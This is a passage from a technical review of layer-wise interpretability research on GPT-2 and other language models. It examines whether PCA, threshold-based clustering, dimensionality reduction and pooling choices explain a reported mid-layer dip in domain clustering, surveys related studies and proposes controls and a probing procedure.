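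Suppose d is 2 and the texts of each domain scatter along that line with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance along the line is then 1 + 0.04, or 1.04. The domains are ten standard deviations apart, so a linear probe would rarely misclassify a text. But if 32 other directions each have a variance of 1.5, because texts differ in length, names or punctuation, PCA keeps those 32 and drops the one that separates the domains.

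PCA can also help. Suppose instead that texts scatter with a standard deviation of 1 in all 768 directions and the domain averages are 6 apart. The squared distance between two texts is then about 1,536 if they share a domain and 1,572 if they don't, with random variation of about 78 either way. If PCA keeps the domain direction and 31 others, the distances become 64 and 100, and the random variation falls to about 16. The difference is still 36, but it goes from less than half the random variation to more than twice it.

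These calculations assume that PCA finds the true directions. With only 600 texts and 768 coordinates, it also picks up directions that reflect chance variation in those texts, so the benefit would be smaller. Methods that compare pairs of texts gain the most from PCA. K-means gains less once it has good centres, because random scatter adds about the same amount to a text's distance from every centre.

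### How much variance did each layer keep?

An experimenter can easily check how much PCA discards. The share of variance that k directions keep, which *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses to estimate how many dimensions a model needs, is

share kept = (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (sum of all λ)

where λ₁ is the variance along the first direction, λ₂ along the second, and so on. *LACE* doesn't report this share for any layer.

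The share of variance held by the first 32 directions could vary widely. In *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture ran about 10,000 random sequences through GPT-2 small and found that the variances roughly followed a power law, falling smoothly from one direction to the next, with larger values in later layers. A power law has no natural cut-off. The first 32 of 768 directions hold about 56 percent of the total variance if the variance of the nth direction is proportional to 1/n, and about 98 percent if it is proportional to 1/n².

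The trend with depth also differs between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the directions needed to reach 50, 70 and 90 percent of the variance, and found opposite trends in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models and those of BERT, Gemma and Llama. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives values for every layer of Pythia-160M, which has 12 blocks, like GPT-2 small. The first direction held 10 percent of the variance among single tokens at state 1, 59 percent at state 3, about 93 percent at states 4 to 7, and 45 percent at state 11. It held 64 percent after the last block, and the final normalisation alone reduced this to 6 percent.

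PCA can keep a high share of the total variance and still lose much of the variance outside the first direction. If the first direction holds 97 percent of the variance and the next 31 hold half of the rest, PCA with 32 directions keeps 98.5 percent of the total but loses half of the variance outside the first. Delisle and Tan describe the same problem in sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from learned features. One of their autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the variance in a Qwen model but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the first direction. Experimenters should therefore report the share kept both with and without the first direction.

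In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) projected GPT-2 small's token vectors onto 32 PCA directions and measured the change in perplexity. At state 12 these directions hold 99 percent of the variance, yet perplexity rose from 29.3 to 269. When Quemy made the same cut at earlier layers and let the remaining blocks run, perplexity rose from 30.2 in the intact model to 646 after a cut at state 1, 322 at state 7 and 188 at state 11.

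The experiment shows that variance is a poor guide to which directions matter for the model's predictions, but it doesn't show that the discarded directions contain information about the domain. Predicting the next word requires far more detail than telling news from dialogue, and Quemy could predict a property as simple as the model's own uncertainty fairly well from about six learned coordinates.

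### A few coordinates dominate GPT-2's vectors

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words. This average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh also found that the GPT-2 vectors of words from the same sentence were no more alike than those of randomly chosen words, which seems discouraging for finding domains.

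Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of this to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed. They used tokens from 128-token Wikipedia passages. The last column below shows how closely the straight-line distances between tokens matched the original distances (as r²) after they removed the three coordinates with the highest variance.

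| GPT-2 state | Average cosine | Share from top three coordinates | Distance pattern left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 64% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 67% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 79% | 0.02 |
| 11 | 0.64 | 81% | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 97% | 0.33 |

The distance pattern depends on a few coordinates from state 3 to state 10. This is probably the effect of the first token, whose size makes any pair that includes it far apart. The start matches the dip in *LACE*, but the end comes three layers later. (The paper prints identical values for removing three coordinates and removing five, so one column may be a mistake.)

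Delisle and Tan provide stronger evidence that the first token is responsible in GPT-2's middle layers. One direction accounted for 96.7 percent of the variance among tokens after a middle block, but only 3.9 percent when they excluded the first position. When they replaced each token's value along that direction with the overall average, the model's loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73. Replacing it with the average for the same position left the loss at 3.93. The direction therefore mainly reflects position and barely helps tell texts apart.

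Quemy places the concentration of variance in GPT-2's final layers instead. Sampling may explain part of the disagreement. About one in 77 of Delisle and Tan's tokens was a first token, while Quemy drew 20,000 positions from 100,000 tokens of running text, which may have included far fewer first tokens. The 96.7 percent figure also doesn't apply to averaged activations, because every average includes exactly one first token.

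Researchers now view anisotropy less negatively than they used to. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews work suggesting that it may be inherent to attention and that perfectly even vectors aren't always compatible with clusters. Clusters can also produce anisotropy, because a few groups of vectors far from zero don't cover all directions. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) grouped the vectors of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, with k-means and centred each group separately, which made the vectors almost isotropic. Uneven vectors can therefore be a sign of the structure that domain studies are meant to find.

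Clustering after PCA depends more on the variance than on the average cosine. Centring removes what all texts have in common and brings the average cosine to about 0, but a coordinate with very high variance still dominates every distance. Timkey and van Schijndel found this in GPT-2's last layer. Subtracting the average didn't make cosines match human judgements of word similarity much better, but dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation did, because every coordinate then counted equally.

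Position can also dominate in a less extreme way. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) split the vectors of GPT-2 and other models into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on context. The position part was large but needed only a few directions, so it could easily take up the first few PCA directions when PCA is run on single tokens. The context part clustered by document or topic.

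### Why PCA helped GPT-2 so much

The dominant coordinates may also explain why PCA nearly doubled GPT-2's purity in Aharoni and Goldberg's experiment. They report that PCA also raised the purity of XLNet, another model that reads only the preceding text, from 30 to 56 percent with five clusters. Timkey and van Schijndel report that the last layers of both models have coordinates with exceptionally high variance.

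The improvement probably came from the step after PCA, fitting a Gaussian mixture. PCA can't have helped by removing those coordinates, because it keeps high-variance directions first. If 50 directions hold nearly all the variance, PCA also barely changes the distances between texts.

A Gaussian mixture that allows any elliptical shape needs 295,296 numbers to describe the shape of each cluster in 768 dimensions, but only 1,275 in 50. Aharoni and Goldberg had 10,000 sentences, or about 2,000 per cluster. With so few sentences in 768 dimensions, each cluster fits its own sentences much more closely than any others, and the fitting can get stuck near its starting point. Common software starts from a k-means clustering, which in GPT-2 would follow the dominant coordinates. When PCA reduces each text to 50 numbers, the fitting can move away from a bad start. BERT's starting clusters were presumably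 good already, so PCA made little difference.

This hypothesis depends on software settings that may have differed. It could be tested by running k-means alone with and without PCA, or by fitting the mixture to standardised vectors. If the hypothesis is right, PCA should hardly change the k-means purity.

### K-means, mixtures and thresholds

K-means searches for the k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each text to its nearest centre. No round of reassigning texts and moving centres can increase the total, so the procedure always stops, but often not at the best solution. Researchers therefore run it from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest total. K-means works best on round groups of similar size. When the texts vary much more along one direction than along the others, it tends to split them by their position along that direction.

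A Gaussian mixture replaces the hard assignment with a probability:

probability of cloud c for text x = (weight of c × density of c at x) / (sum of the same product over all clouds)

Each text then counts toward a cloud's weight, centre and shape in proportion to this probability. Because the clouds can stretch, a mixture can handle one dominant direction better than k-means if there are enough texts to estimate the clouds' shapes.

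*LACE* calls its method "online K-means" and gives a cosine distance threshold but no update rule. Presumably, a text farther than this threshold from every centre starts a new cluster. Online k-means often has a fixed number of centres, but the appendix plots are labelled with the number of clusters at each layer, which suggests that the number varied.

The missing details can change the groups. A centre may be the average of all its texts, move a fixed fraction toward each new one, or stay at the first text. With a fixed fraction, recent texts count more than old ones. If all the scientific texts came first, then the news and then the dialogues, a centre could drift from one domain to the next. Shuffling the texts prevents this drift, but the groups still depend on the order.

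### The same threshold at different layers

The threshold in *LACE*, about 32 degrees, requires a cosine of at least 0.85. How strict this is depends on how the vectors are spread. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, the median cosine between the vectors of two papers was 0.833, so somewhat less than half of all pairs would have been within the threshold. After the study centred the vectors, removed the top direction and rescaled the coordinates, the median was −0.010, far below the required 0.85.

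The next table shows how likely the vectors of two texts are to be within 32 degrees of each other if such vectors are spread evenly over a given number of dimensions and contain no domain information. The values are calculated, not measured.

| Dimensions | Chance that two texts are close enough | Expected close pairs among 600 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 31,700 |
| 4 | 3.4% | 6,100 |
| 8 | 0.19% | 330 |
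| 16 | 0.0008% | 1.4 |
| 32 | 0.00000002% | 0.00003 |

If the texts were spread evenly in 32 dimensions, nearly every text would start its own group, giving about 600 groups and a purity of about 1. In two dimensions, at most 11 centres fit around the circle at least 32 degrees apart, and purity would be around 0.4. Neither cloud contains any information about domain.

If one direction accounts for most of the variance, the centred texts fall on both sides of zero along it, so most vectors point in one of two opposite directions. If the texts have only two lengths and length accounts for nearly all the variance, the threshold produces two groups and purity is about 0.35.

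The clusters are messier when the texts are spread more smoothly. Suppose the dominant direction holds 97 percent of the variance, texts follow a bell curve along it, and the remaining variance is spread evenly over the other 31 directions. About 78 percent of the texts are within 32 degrees of the main axis and form two large groups. The others are close to the overall average, where small differences in the other directions determine their angles, and nearly all of them form single-text groups. The result is about 130 groups and a purity of about 0.50.

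The purity curve could therefore start at 1, fall to 0.50 in the middle layers and return to 1 even if no layer contained domain information, provided the variance was evenly spread in the early and late layers and dominated by one direction in between. Real layers are less extreme, and purity in *LACE* recovers from layer 8, whereas Pythia-160M's dominant direction still held 78 percent of the variance at state 10. The cluster counts in the appendix plots would show how far this explanation applies.

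The threshold can also miss real domains. If domains are equally large and equally distant from each other, the average cosine between two texts from the same domain, after centring, is roughly the share of variance explained by differences between domains. A typical pair from one domain therefore falls within the threshold only if these differences explain at least about 85 percent of the variance. A text can join an established centre more easily, because the centre averages out the scatter of its texts, but the differences must still explain at least about 72 percent.

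Suppose domain explains 30 percent of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over 32 dimensions. The domain averages would be more than six standard deviations apart, and k-means with three clusters would recover the domains almost without error. The threshold would produce more than 500 groups. Purity would be close to 1 with both methods, although chance purity is about 0.36 for the three clusters and at least 0.89 for the 500 groups.

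Without centring, the threshold would probably have been too loose. At state 8 the average cosine between GPT-2's tokens is 0.46, so the cosine distance between averages of 30 random tokens would be only about 0.04, and nearly all texts would fall into one group. This suggests that the PCA in *LACE* centred the vectors, as standard programs do.

### t-SNE and UMAP

Many researchers use t-SNE or UMAP instead of PCA to draw vectors in two dimensions. Both methods are designed to keep each text near its closest neighbours, but they show distances between texts that are farther apart less accurately.

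t-SNE converts the distances from each text to the others into probabilities that they are its neighbours, then arranges the points on a page so that the distances there give similar probabilities. It scales distances differently for each text, depending on how closely other texts surround it. UMAP links each text to a set number of nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart.

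The size of a group, its density and its distance from other groups in the plot are therefore unreliable. A sparse group may look as compact as a dense one, and a slight thinning in a continuous series of texts may appear as a wide gap. Running a clustering algorithm on the two-dimensional points carries these distortions into the clusters. Layers are also hard to compare, because each one gets its own layout.

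In *A ripple in time*, Kolpakov and Rivin (2023) converted the State of the Union addresses of US presidents into vectors with GPT-2. When they reduced the vectors with UMAP, they saw a sharp break between 1927 and 1928. When they clustered the original vectors, the separation started around 1941. They consider the break confirmed with minor differences, but the gap of about 13 years affects the interpretation. Their explanations include Franklin Roosevelt's heavy reliance on speechwriters and changes in the United States after the Second World War. A separation around 1941 fits both explanations much better than a break in 1927, which is too early for either because Roosevelt took office in 1933. Kolpakov and Rivin suggest, however, that the first changes had probably appeared by 1927.

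Two similar methods, TriMAP and PaCMAP, also put the break in GPT-2's vectors at 1927–28. They too are nonlinear methods that favour a readable layout over exact distances, so their agreement is limited confirmation. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the reduced vectors broke at 1920–21 and the original ones about 16 years later. Both models' vectors clearly change over time, since addresses from nearby years were close together before any reduction, but the date of the break depends on the method.

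### Controls

An experimenter could find out how much of the U-shaped curve comes from PCA and the clustering rule by changing one setting at a time.

| Change | Sign that the setting caused the dip |
|---|---|
| Use k-means with 3, 5 and 10 clusters at every layer, with 20 random starts each | Dip disappears |
| Keep 2, 8, 32, 128 or all PCA directions | Dip moves or changes depth |
| Try thresholds from 0.05 to 1 | Dip moves or turns into a peak |
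| Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before PCA | Dip disappears |
| Shuffle the texts 20 times | Dip is no larger than the differences between orders |

An experimenter can also set the threshold separately for each layer, for example so that 10 percent of all pairs fall within it. The threshold would then be about equally strict in every layer, although the number of groups could still differ.

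The labels allow a more direct test of PCA's effect. At each layer, the experimenter averages the vectors in each domain and measures the squared distances between these averages before and after PCA. If 32 directions keep 95 percent of this separation in the early and late layers but only 40 percent in the middle ones, PCA is hiding the domains in the middle layers. If they keep 95 percent everywhere and purity still dips with a fixed number of clusters, the next thing to check is whether texts within each domain are more spread out in the middle layers.

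## At what depth do other studies find domain or topic structure?

Tathe reported that domains cluster well in GPT-2's early layers, poorly in the middle and well again at the end, a pattern no other study seems to have found. Some researchers find the kind of text easiest to detect in the first few layers, and others in the middle or near the end. Much of the disagreement arises because they used different labels, different models and different ways of reducing a text to one vector.

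### GPT-2's first block

Some neurons in GPT-2 small respond to the kind of text around a word as early as the first block. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found them almost entirely from the model's weights. Six of the block's twelve attention heads spread their attention over a long stretch of earlier text, and their attention depends only weakly on which words are there. Gibson approximated what these heads pass to a neuron as a weighted sum:

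effect on the neuron ≈ sum over the tokens so far of (weight for the token's position) × (effect of that token on the neuron)

A head divides its raw scores by their total so that its weights add up to 1. This total depends on the whole text, so such a simple sum would not normally work. But the total was fairly stable for these six heads, so Gibson took the totals from one ordinary text and reused them for all others. Program code was an exception for two of the heads, because it contains unusually few common words such as "the".

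Gibson used this sum to list the words that push a neuron hardest in each direction. For one neuron, "UK", "favour", "centre" and "BBC" push one way and "favor", "color", "center" and "Texas" push the other, so it distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Gibson found at least 100 such neurons, but set the threshold to obtain that many. Gibson computed the lists assuming that the current word is "the", halfway through the longest text GPT-2 can process.

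These neurons work much like a word count, which supports Tathe's idea that early layers separate domains by vocabulary. They fit less well with the idea that attention blurs domains by mixing information across tokens. In the first block, attention gives even a neutral word like "the" a vector that depends on whether the surrounding text is British or American. If this happens to most tokens, the average vectors for British and American text move further apart. Attention could still have the opposite effect in later blocks, which Gibson didn't study.

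### Three small studies of GPT-2's later layers

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, used the set-up closest to Tathe's. They wrote synthetic prompts of three types (sentiment, addition and factual questions), averaged the hidden states over tokens, and trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict the prompt type. In GPT-2 small, accuracy rose with depth without dipping.

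This short workshop paper is weak evidence, however. Raja and Vats don't report how many prompts they used, and one of their plots uses a t-SNE setting of about three neighbours per point, which suggests very few. At the last layer of GPT-2 small, the classifier was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among three equally common types. Simply checking whether the prompt contains a sum would be more accurate. The GPT-2 Medium results are also hard to reconcile, since the main text gives 73 percent for the last layer and the appendix gives nearly 90 percent for the final layers.

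A 2026 LessWrong post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, examines topic and form separately. It uses 688 short texts in seven categories, including Python code, mathematics and conversation, and expresses most ideas in three forms that differ in how many symbols they use. The author used sparse autoencoders to convert GPT-2's hidden states into features. Two forms of the same topic shared few of the features that specialised in one category, which suggests that those features mostly responded to form. The full set of features followed topic instead, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.50 between texts on the same topic in different forms, compared with 0.14 between texts on different topics.

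According to the post, this grouping by topic appears in all layers of GPT-2 small, but the author tested only layers 6, 8, 10 and 11. Layer 6 is state 6 or 7, depending on whether the author recorded the vector before or after the block. Both states are within the dip in *LACE*, so topic visibly affected similarity at a depth where Tathe's clusters were poor. The two results can both be correct, because a gap between average cosines doesn't guarantee separate clusters, and converting states into features changes which differences count most. In Gemma 2 9B, a much larger model, grouping by topic appeared only at the last of the four layers tested, which is close to the output.

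Another informal post, *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, is about clusters of tokens within a single text. It covers four sizes of GPT-2 and two other model families, using eight real texts and one string of repeated full stops. Results differed greatly even within the GPT-2 family. On the real texts, the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 reached 0.87 to 0.97 in GPT-2 small but stayed between about 0.01 and 0.16 in the two largest GPT-2 models.

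These clusters are not direct evidence about domain, since two tokens from one text always have the same domain. The post's comparison with untrained models is more useful. In GPT-2 Large with random weights, about 75 percent of token pairs had a cosine above 0.9, far more than in the trained version. Clusters can therefore form without learning, and training seems to keep the tokens apart. The author did not run this comparison for GPT-2 small.

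### Larger models

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) report the clearest early peak in topic structure. They used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the vector of each prompt's last token. Their clustering method finds dense regions and doesn't need a preset number of clusters. When each prompt began with five solved examples from the same subject, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and subjects peaked at 0.82 in Llama3-8b (around layer 3 or 4 of 32), 0.72 in Llama3-70b (layer 7 of 80) and 0.63 in Mistral-7B (layer 5 of 32).

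The examples may account for much of this agreement. Doimo and colleagues drew them from a set that contains exactly five per subject, so all the five-example prompts on a subject include the same five questions. The prompts could cluster by subject because of this shared wording alone. Without examples, the method found fewer than 40 clusters, too few to separate all 57 subjects, and ARI stayed below 0.27, with a broad plateau up to layer 13 in Llama3-8b.

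Subject structure fades in the second half of these networks, where the last token has to supply the answer. In Llama3-8b, the number of clusters falls to between 10 and 20 after layer 16. After Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned models on such questions, the late clusters followed the answer letter (A, B, C or D), with an ARI of about 0.45 in Llama3-70b. Fine-tuning doesn't always reorganise a model this way. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) reports that hidden states in several models separated queries by domain, and that fine-tuning left this separation largely unchanged.

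In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) averaged activations over all tokens and found a different profile, with genre becoming easier to identify with depth in both collections of texts they tested. They trained simple classifiers to identify genre from the averaged activations at each layer of Mistral-7B. One collection consisted of passages that a version of Mistral had written, in five categories such as narrative, speech and code. The other was CORE, a collection of web pages, which they sorted into eight categories such as news reports, opinion and personal blogs. They gave every genre equal weight in the F1 score, which combines how many texts of a genre the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that genre. The score reached 0.98 for the synthetic passages and 0.71 for CORE.

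The same model, averaging and type of classifier scored 0.98 on synthetic text but 0.71 on web pages, which have more categories and less obvious boundaries between them. If Tathe's 600 texts were synthetic, real articles and conversations might give a much lower curve, perhaps with a different shape.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) also found that probe accuracy for topic peaked in late layers. It studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. In one of them, MDLM, which has GPT-2's architecture and 12 blocks, a linear probe for topic was most accurate at the last block (79.1 percent). In two larger models, accuracy peaked at layer 23 of 28 (95.3 percent) and layer 28 of 32 (95.7 percent). The paper suggests that topic needs deeper processing because it depends on many tokens at once. However, Gibson's first-block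 neurons show that some properties that depend on many tokens are available much earlier.

*Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) found that depth made hardly any difference. The study fed hidden states from a small model, ERNIE-4.5-0.3B, into a topic model, which describes each text as a mixture of topics. It then compared the results with the 20 online discussion groups the texts came from. Purity was 0.501 at layer 6, 0.512 at layer 12 and 0.520 at the final layer. These are averages over several topic counts, with five random seeds for each, so they are probably fairly stable. The study tested only three depths, though, so it could easily have missed a dip.

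The main evidence for a peak in the middle layers comes from broader collections of tasks. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested three models on MTEB, a benchmark that uses text vectors for classification, clustering, search and other tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2 to 16 percent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers gives an advantage even if they differ only by chance, but probably not one as large as 16 percent.

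*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) extends this to Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models on a multilingual version of MTEB. Intermediate layers again beat the final layer in all models. The study also compared points within a block, such as before and after normalisation. For all but one model, choosing the best layer helped at least as much as choosing the best point within a block, and choosing both helped most.

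The table lists the studies that used labels for domain, topic or kind of text.

| Study | Model | Vector | Labels | Strongest depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raja and Vats | GPT-2 small | Average over tokens | 3 kinds of prompt | Rises towards the end |
| *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* | GPT-2 small | Autoencoder features | 7 categories | Present at all 4 layers tested |
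| Doimo and colleagues | Llama3-8b, five examples | Last token | 57 subjects | Layers 3–4 of 32 |
| Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Average over tokens | 5 or 8 genres | Rises towards the end |
| *Steering Without Breaking* | MDLM | Hidden state | Topic | Last of 12 blocks |
| *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* | ERNIE-4.5-0.3B | Hidden state | 20 discussion groups | Last layer, by a small margin |

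### Does any study find a dip in the middle?

The nearest match to Tathe's curve comes from *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026), which tested every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on MTEB. Performance on classification, search and text similarity improved over the early layers, fell at about 40 to 60 percent of the model's depth, and then recovered. In a 12-block model, that would be roughly layers 5 to 7, within Tathe's dip at layers 3 to 7.

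Performance in these models started low and rose before it dipped, whereas Tathe found high purity from the start. The dip was absent from the clustering tasks, which use k-means and are scored by V-measure. Scores on these tasks generally improved with depth, although they fluctuated from layer to layer. These tasks are the most relevant comparison because Tathe also clustered texts, and their results don't support a general dip in clustering.

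Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether vectors reflect meaning or just shared words. Each test item had a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that reused most of the sentence's words but meant something else. A layer passed an item if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. With averaged vectors, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. With last-token vectors, it mostly stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers.

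We would expect this contrast if an enormous first-token vector caused part of the dip, because that vector enters every average but isn't part of the last token's vector. It can't be the whole explanation, because Rizwan and colleagues trained another set of probes to identify a token from its own hidden state, with no averaging, and these also did worst around the middle. They conclude that the middle layers suppress the wording of a text before its meaning is fully organised. These results make Tathe's similar explanation of the GPT-2 curve somewhat more plausible, at least for larger models.

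*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* is harder to reconcile with the dip, because it got good results at 60 percent of the depth in models from the same two families. It may have avoided the dip by reading the vectors after a normalisation inside the block, which would stop the first token from dominating an average. Researchers could test this guess by repeating Rizwan and colleagues' experiment with the first token left out.

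A smaller dip appears in the sentiment results of *Steering Without Breaking*. The study includes two diffusion models with GPT-2's architecture, and counts layers from 0, so layer 0 is probably the output of the first block. These are some of the probe accuracies, in percent:

| Layer | MDLM | SEDD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.9 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| 6 | 83.1 | 79.9 |
| 8 | 84.7 | 82.1 |
| 11 | 84.4 | 83.2 |

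The paper describes accuracy as increasing with depth in all its models, but in SEDD it falls by almost 4 points before recovering. MDLM has the same architecture and no dip, so the architecture alone doesn't produce one. Sentiment is also a different property from domain, and a difference of a few points could be chance if the test set was small.

### How pooling, labels and models change the curve

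Where the curve starts depends largely on whether the experimenter averages over all tokens or uses only the last one. At state 0, before the first layer, an average includes every token in the text, while the last token's vector represents only that token. If all prompts end with the same word, their last-token vectors at state 0 are identical, apart from any position vector, so a clustering algorithm has no way to separate them by topic. A curve based on such a token must start at chance level and rise, while a curve based on averages can start high. This follows from the architecture and applies to any model of this type.

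In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer the same multiple-choice questions either by picking the correct option or by eliminating the wrong ones. Every prompt ended with the same new, untrained token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that token's vectors for the two kinds of prompt were mixed together in the early layers, clearly separate in the middle layers, and less separate near the end. Separation followed an inverted U, and it had to start low because the token was identical in both kinds of prompt.

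In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested how pooling affects which layer works best, using probes trained on 25 models and 13 datasets, including news articles sorted by topic. With averaged vectors, the best layer was in the early part of the model in 61.1 percent of runs. With CLS, a token that models like BERT use to represent a whole text, it was in the late part in 66.8 percent. They argue that averaging makes evidence from individual words available early, while a single token accumulates it over many layers. The mix of models and tasks differed between pooling methods, so some of the difference may have other causes.

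The best layer can also have only a small advantage over the others. Across encoder models such as BERT, it beat the last layer by an average of 3 percentage points. When the differences between layers are this small, a different sample of texts could easily move the peak by several layers. Batra and colleagues tested GPT-2 only on multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show which layer's averaged activations separate topics best.

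The choice of labels matters because some are easier to identify from the words than others. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) used a probe to identify which source a search query referred to. The probe did better on the first layers than on the middle ones, which the paper attributes to the source's name appearing in the query. Tathe's labels are probably also easy to identify from the words, which would explain the high purity in the first layers, but the fall that follows still needs an explanation.

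Layers at different depths can also group texts by different properties. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, fed 2,048 web texts to 24 models and used the last token's activations to find each text's ten nearest neighbours at each layer. For one text about ice climbing, many of the neighbours at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. None of the ten neighbours at layer 30 were the same as those at layer 10.

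Seven of the ten neighbours at layer 10 also appeared at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a model from another company, whereas two random lists would share about 0.05 neighbours on average. Wolfram and Schein found that, for every pair of models, layers at proportionally similar depths shared more neighbours than other layers did. This suggests that differences between models explain less of the disagreement than differences in pooling and labels do.

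The 24 models did not include GPT-2, and the pattern changed for some kinds of input. But if GPT-2 goes through a similar sequence, a dip caused by its own processing should appear at about the same relative depth elsewhere. Rizwan and colleagues found such a dip for several tasks but not for clustering, so the evidence is mixed.

### Controls for vocabulary and training

Measuring domain or topic structure at each layer doesn't by itself show how much of it the model computed and how much was already present in the words. Four controls help separate the two, and most of the studies above ran at most one.

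State 0, the embedding layer, gives the score that the model's token vectors achieve without any context. Later layers have to beat this score to show that the blocks separate domains more clearly. In the sentiment results for MDLM, accuracy was already 80.9 percent at layer 0, so the rest of the network added less than 4 points. Sam and colleagues found that averaged input vectors gave purer clusters than BERT, which also suggests that this baseline can be strong on long texts.

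As a baseline, Goudarzi and colleagues clustered their solutions to mathematics problems using TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that few other texts contain. They used the same clustering procedure as for the model's activations. The word-based clusters matched the topic labels much better, with an ARI of 0.38 compared with 0.10. More than 70 percent of the solutions came from one topic in 81.8 percent of the word-based clusters, but in only 36.9 percent of the activation clusters.

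A model's activations can therefore reveal less about topic than a simple word count does. Goudarzi and colleagues measured how active each part of the model was rather than averaging hidden states, so the size of the gap may be different for GPT-2. If word counts also beat all 12 layers in Tathe's experiment, it would be worth finding out what GPT-2's vectors encode more strongly than domain. *Probe, Don't Prompt* used an even simpler baseline, a search for the source's name in the query.

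**An untrained model.** Random weights remove everything the model has learned, but they don't remove vocabulary. If each token in the table has an independent random vector, then at state 0, ignoring position, two texts' averages differ as follows:

expected squared distance = c × sum over all tokens of (share in text 1 − share in text 2)²

Here a token's share is the fraction of the text that it makes up, and c is the average squared length of a token vector. The distance depends only on how often each token occurs, so an untrained model at state 0 is effectively another word-count baseline. (This is a derivation, and it doesn't cover the later layers.)

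Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues ran this control at every layer of Mistral-7B, and the trained model did better in both collections. They conclude that their probes don't rely on spurious correlations, but the result doesn't show that. Training gives related words such as "doctor" and "nurse" similar vectors, so the trained model could do better because of its token table alone. It could also be better at detecting accidental differences between the sources, such as formatting. Keeping the trained token table and randomising only the blocks would show more precisely what the blocks contribute.

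The untrained control would be especially useful because Tathe uses a fixed distance threshold. In the untrained GPT-2 Large described earlier, most of the token vectors in a text came to point in nearly the same direction. If the averages of whole texts also draw closer together or spread apart with depth, that alone could change purity. A U-shaped curve from GPT-2 small with random weights would show that the method can produce the shape without any learned structure.

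Shuffling the tokens within a text shouldn't change its average at state 0, since the average contains the same token and position vectors. This provides a way to check the code. Any change in later layers must come from word order, including the change in which token comes first.

Nobody seems to have published layer-by-layer results on domain clusters for shuffled texts. The distractors in Rizwan and colleagues' test serve a similar purpose, because they keep most of the words but change the meaning. The Llama and Gemma models became more reliable at separating paraphrases from distractors only in their later layers. Even models trained to compare meanings struggled when the distractor changed only a detail, such as a colour or who did what to whom. Late layers therefore seem to represent more than vocabulary, but they remain sensitive to shared words.

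## What can a trained probe show that clustering cannot?

Researchers look for domain or topic at each layer with either clustering or trained probes. A probe can ignore differences unrelated to domain, so it can classify domain accurately at a layer where cluster purity is low. But it can also do so for reasons that have little to do with the model, so researchers need several checks to interpret its accuracy.

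### A domain probe for each layer

With three domains, a linear probe computes one score for each:

score for domain k = wₖ · x + bₖ

Here x is the text's pooled vector, wₖ is a list of 768 learned weights and bₖ is a learned offset. The probe picks the domain with the highest score. Researchers usually train it by logistic regression, which converts the scores into probabilities and adjusts the weights to give the correct domains high probabilities.

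For Tathe's 600 texts, an experimenter could

1. average each text's hidden states at each of the 13 states, leaving out the first token;
2. set 120 texts aside for testing, with all passages from one article on the same side of the split;
3. standardise each coordinate, using the mean and standard deviation of the 480 training texts;
4. train a separate probe for each state;
5. measure accuracy on the 120 test texts, then repeat everything with other splits.

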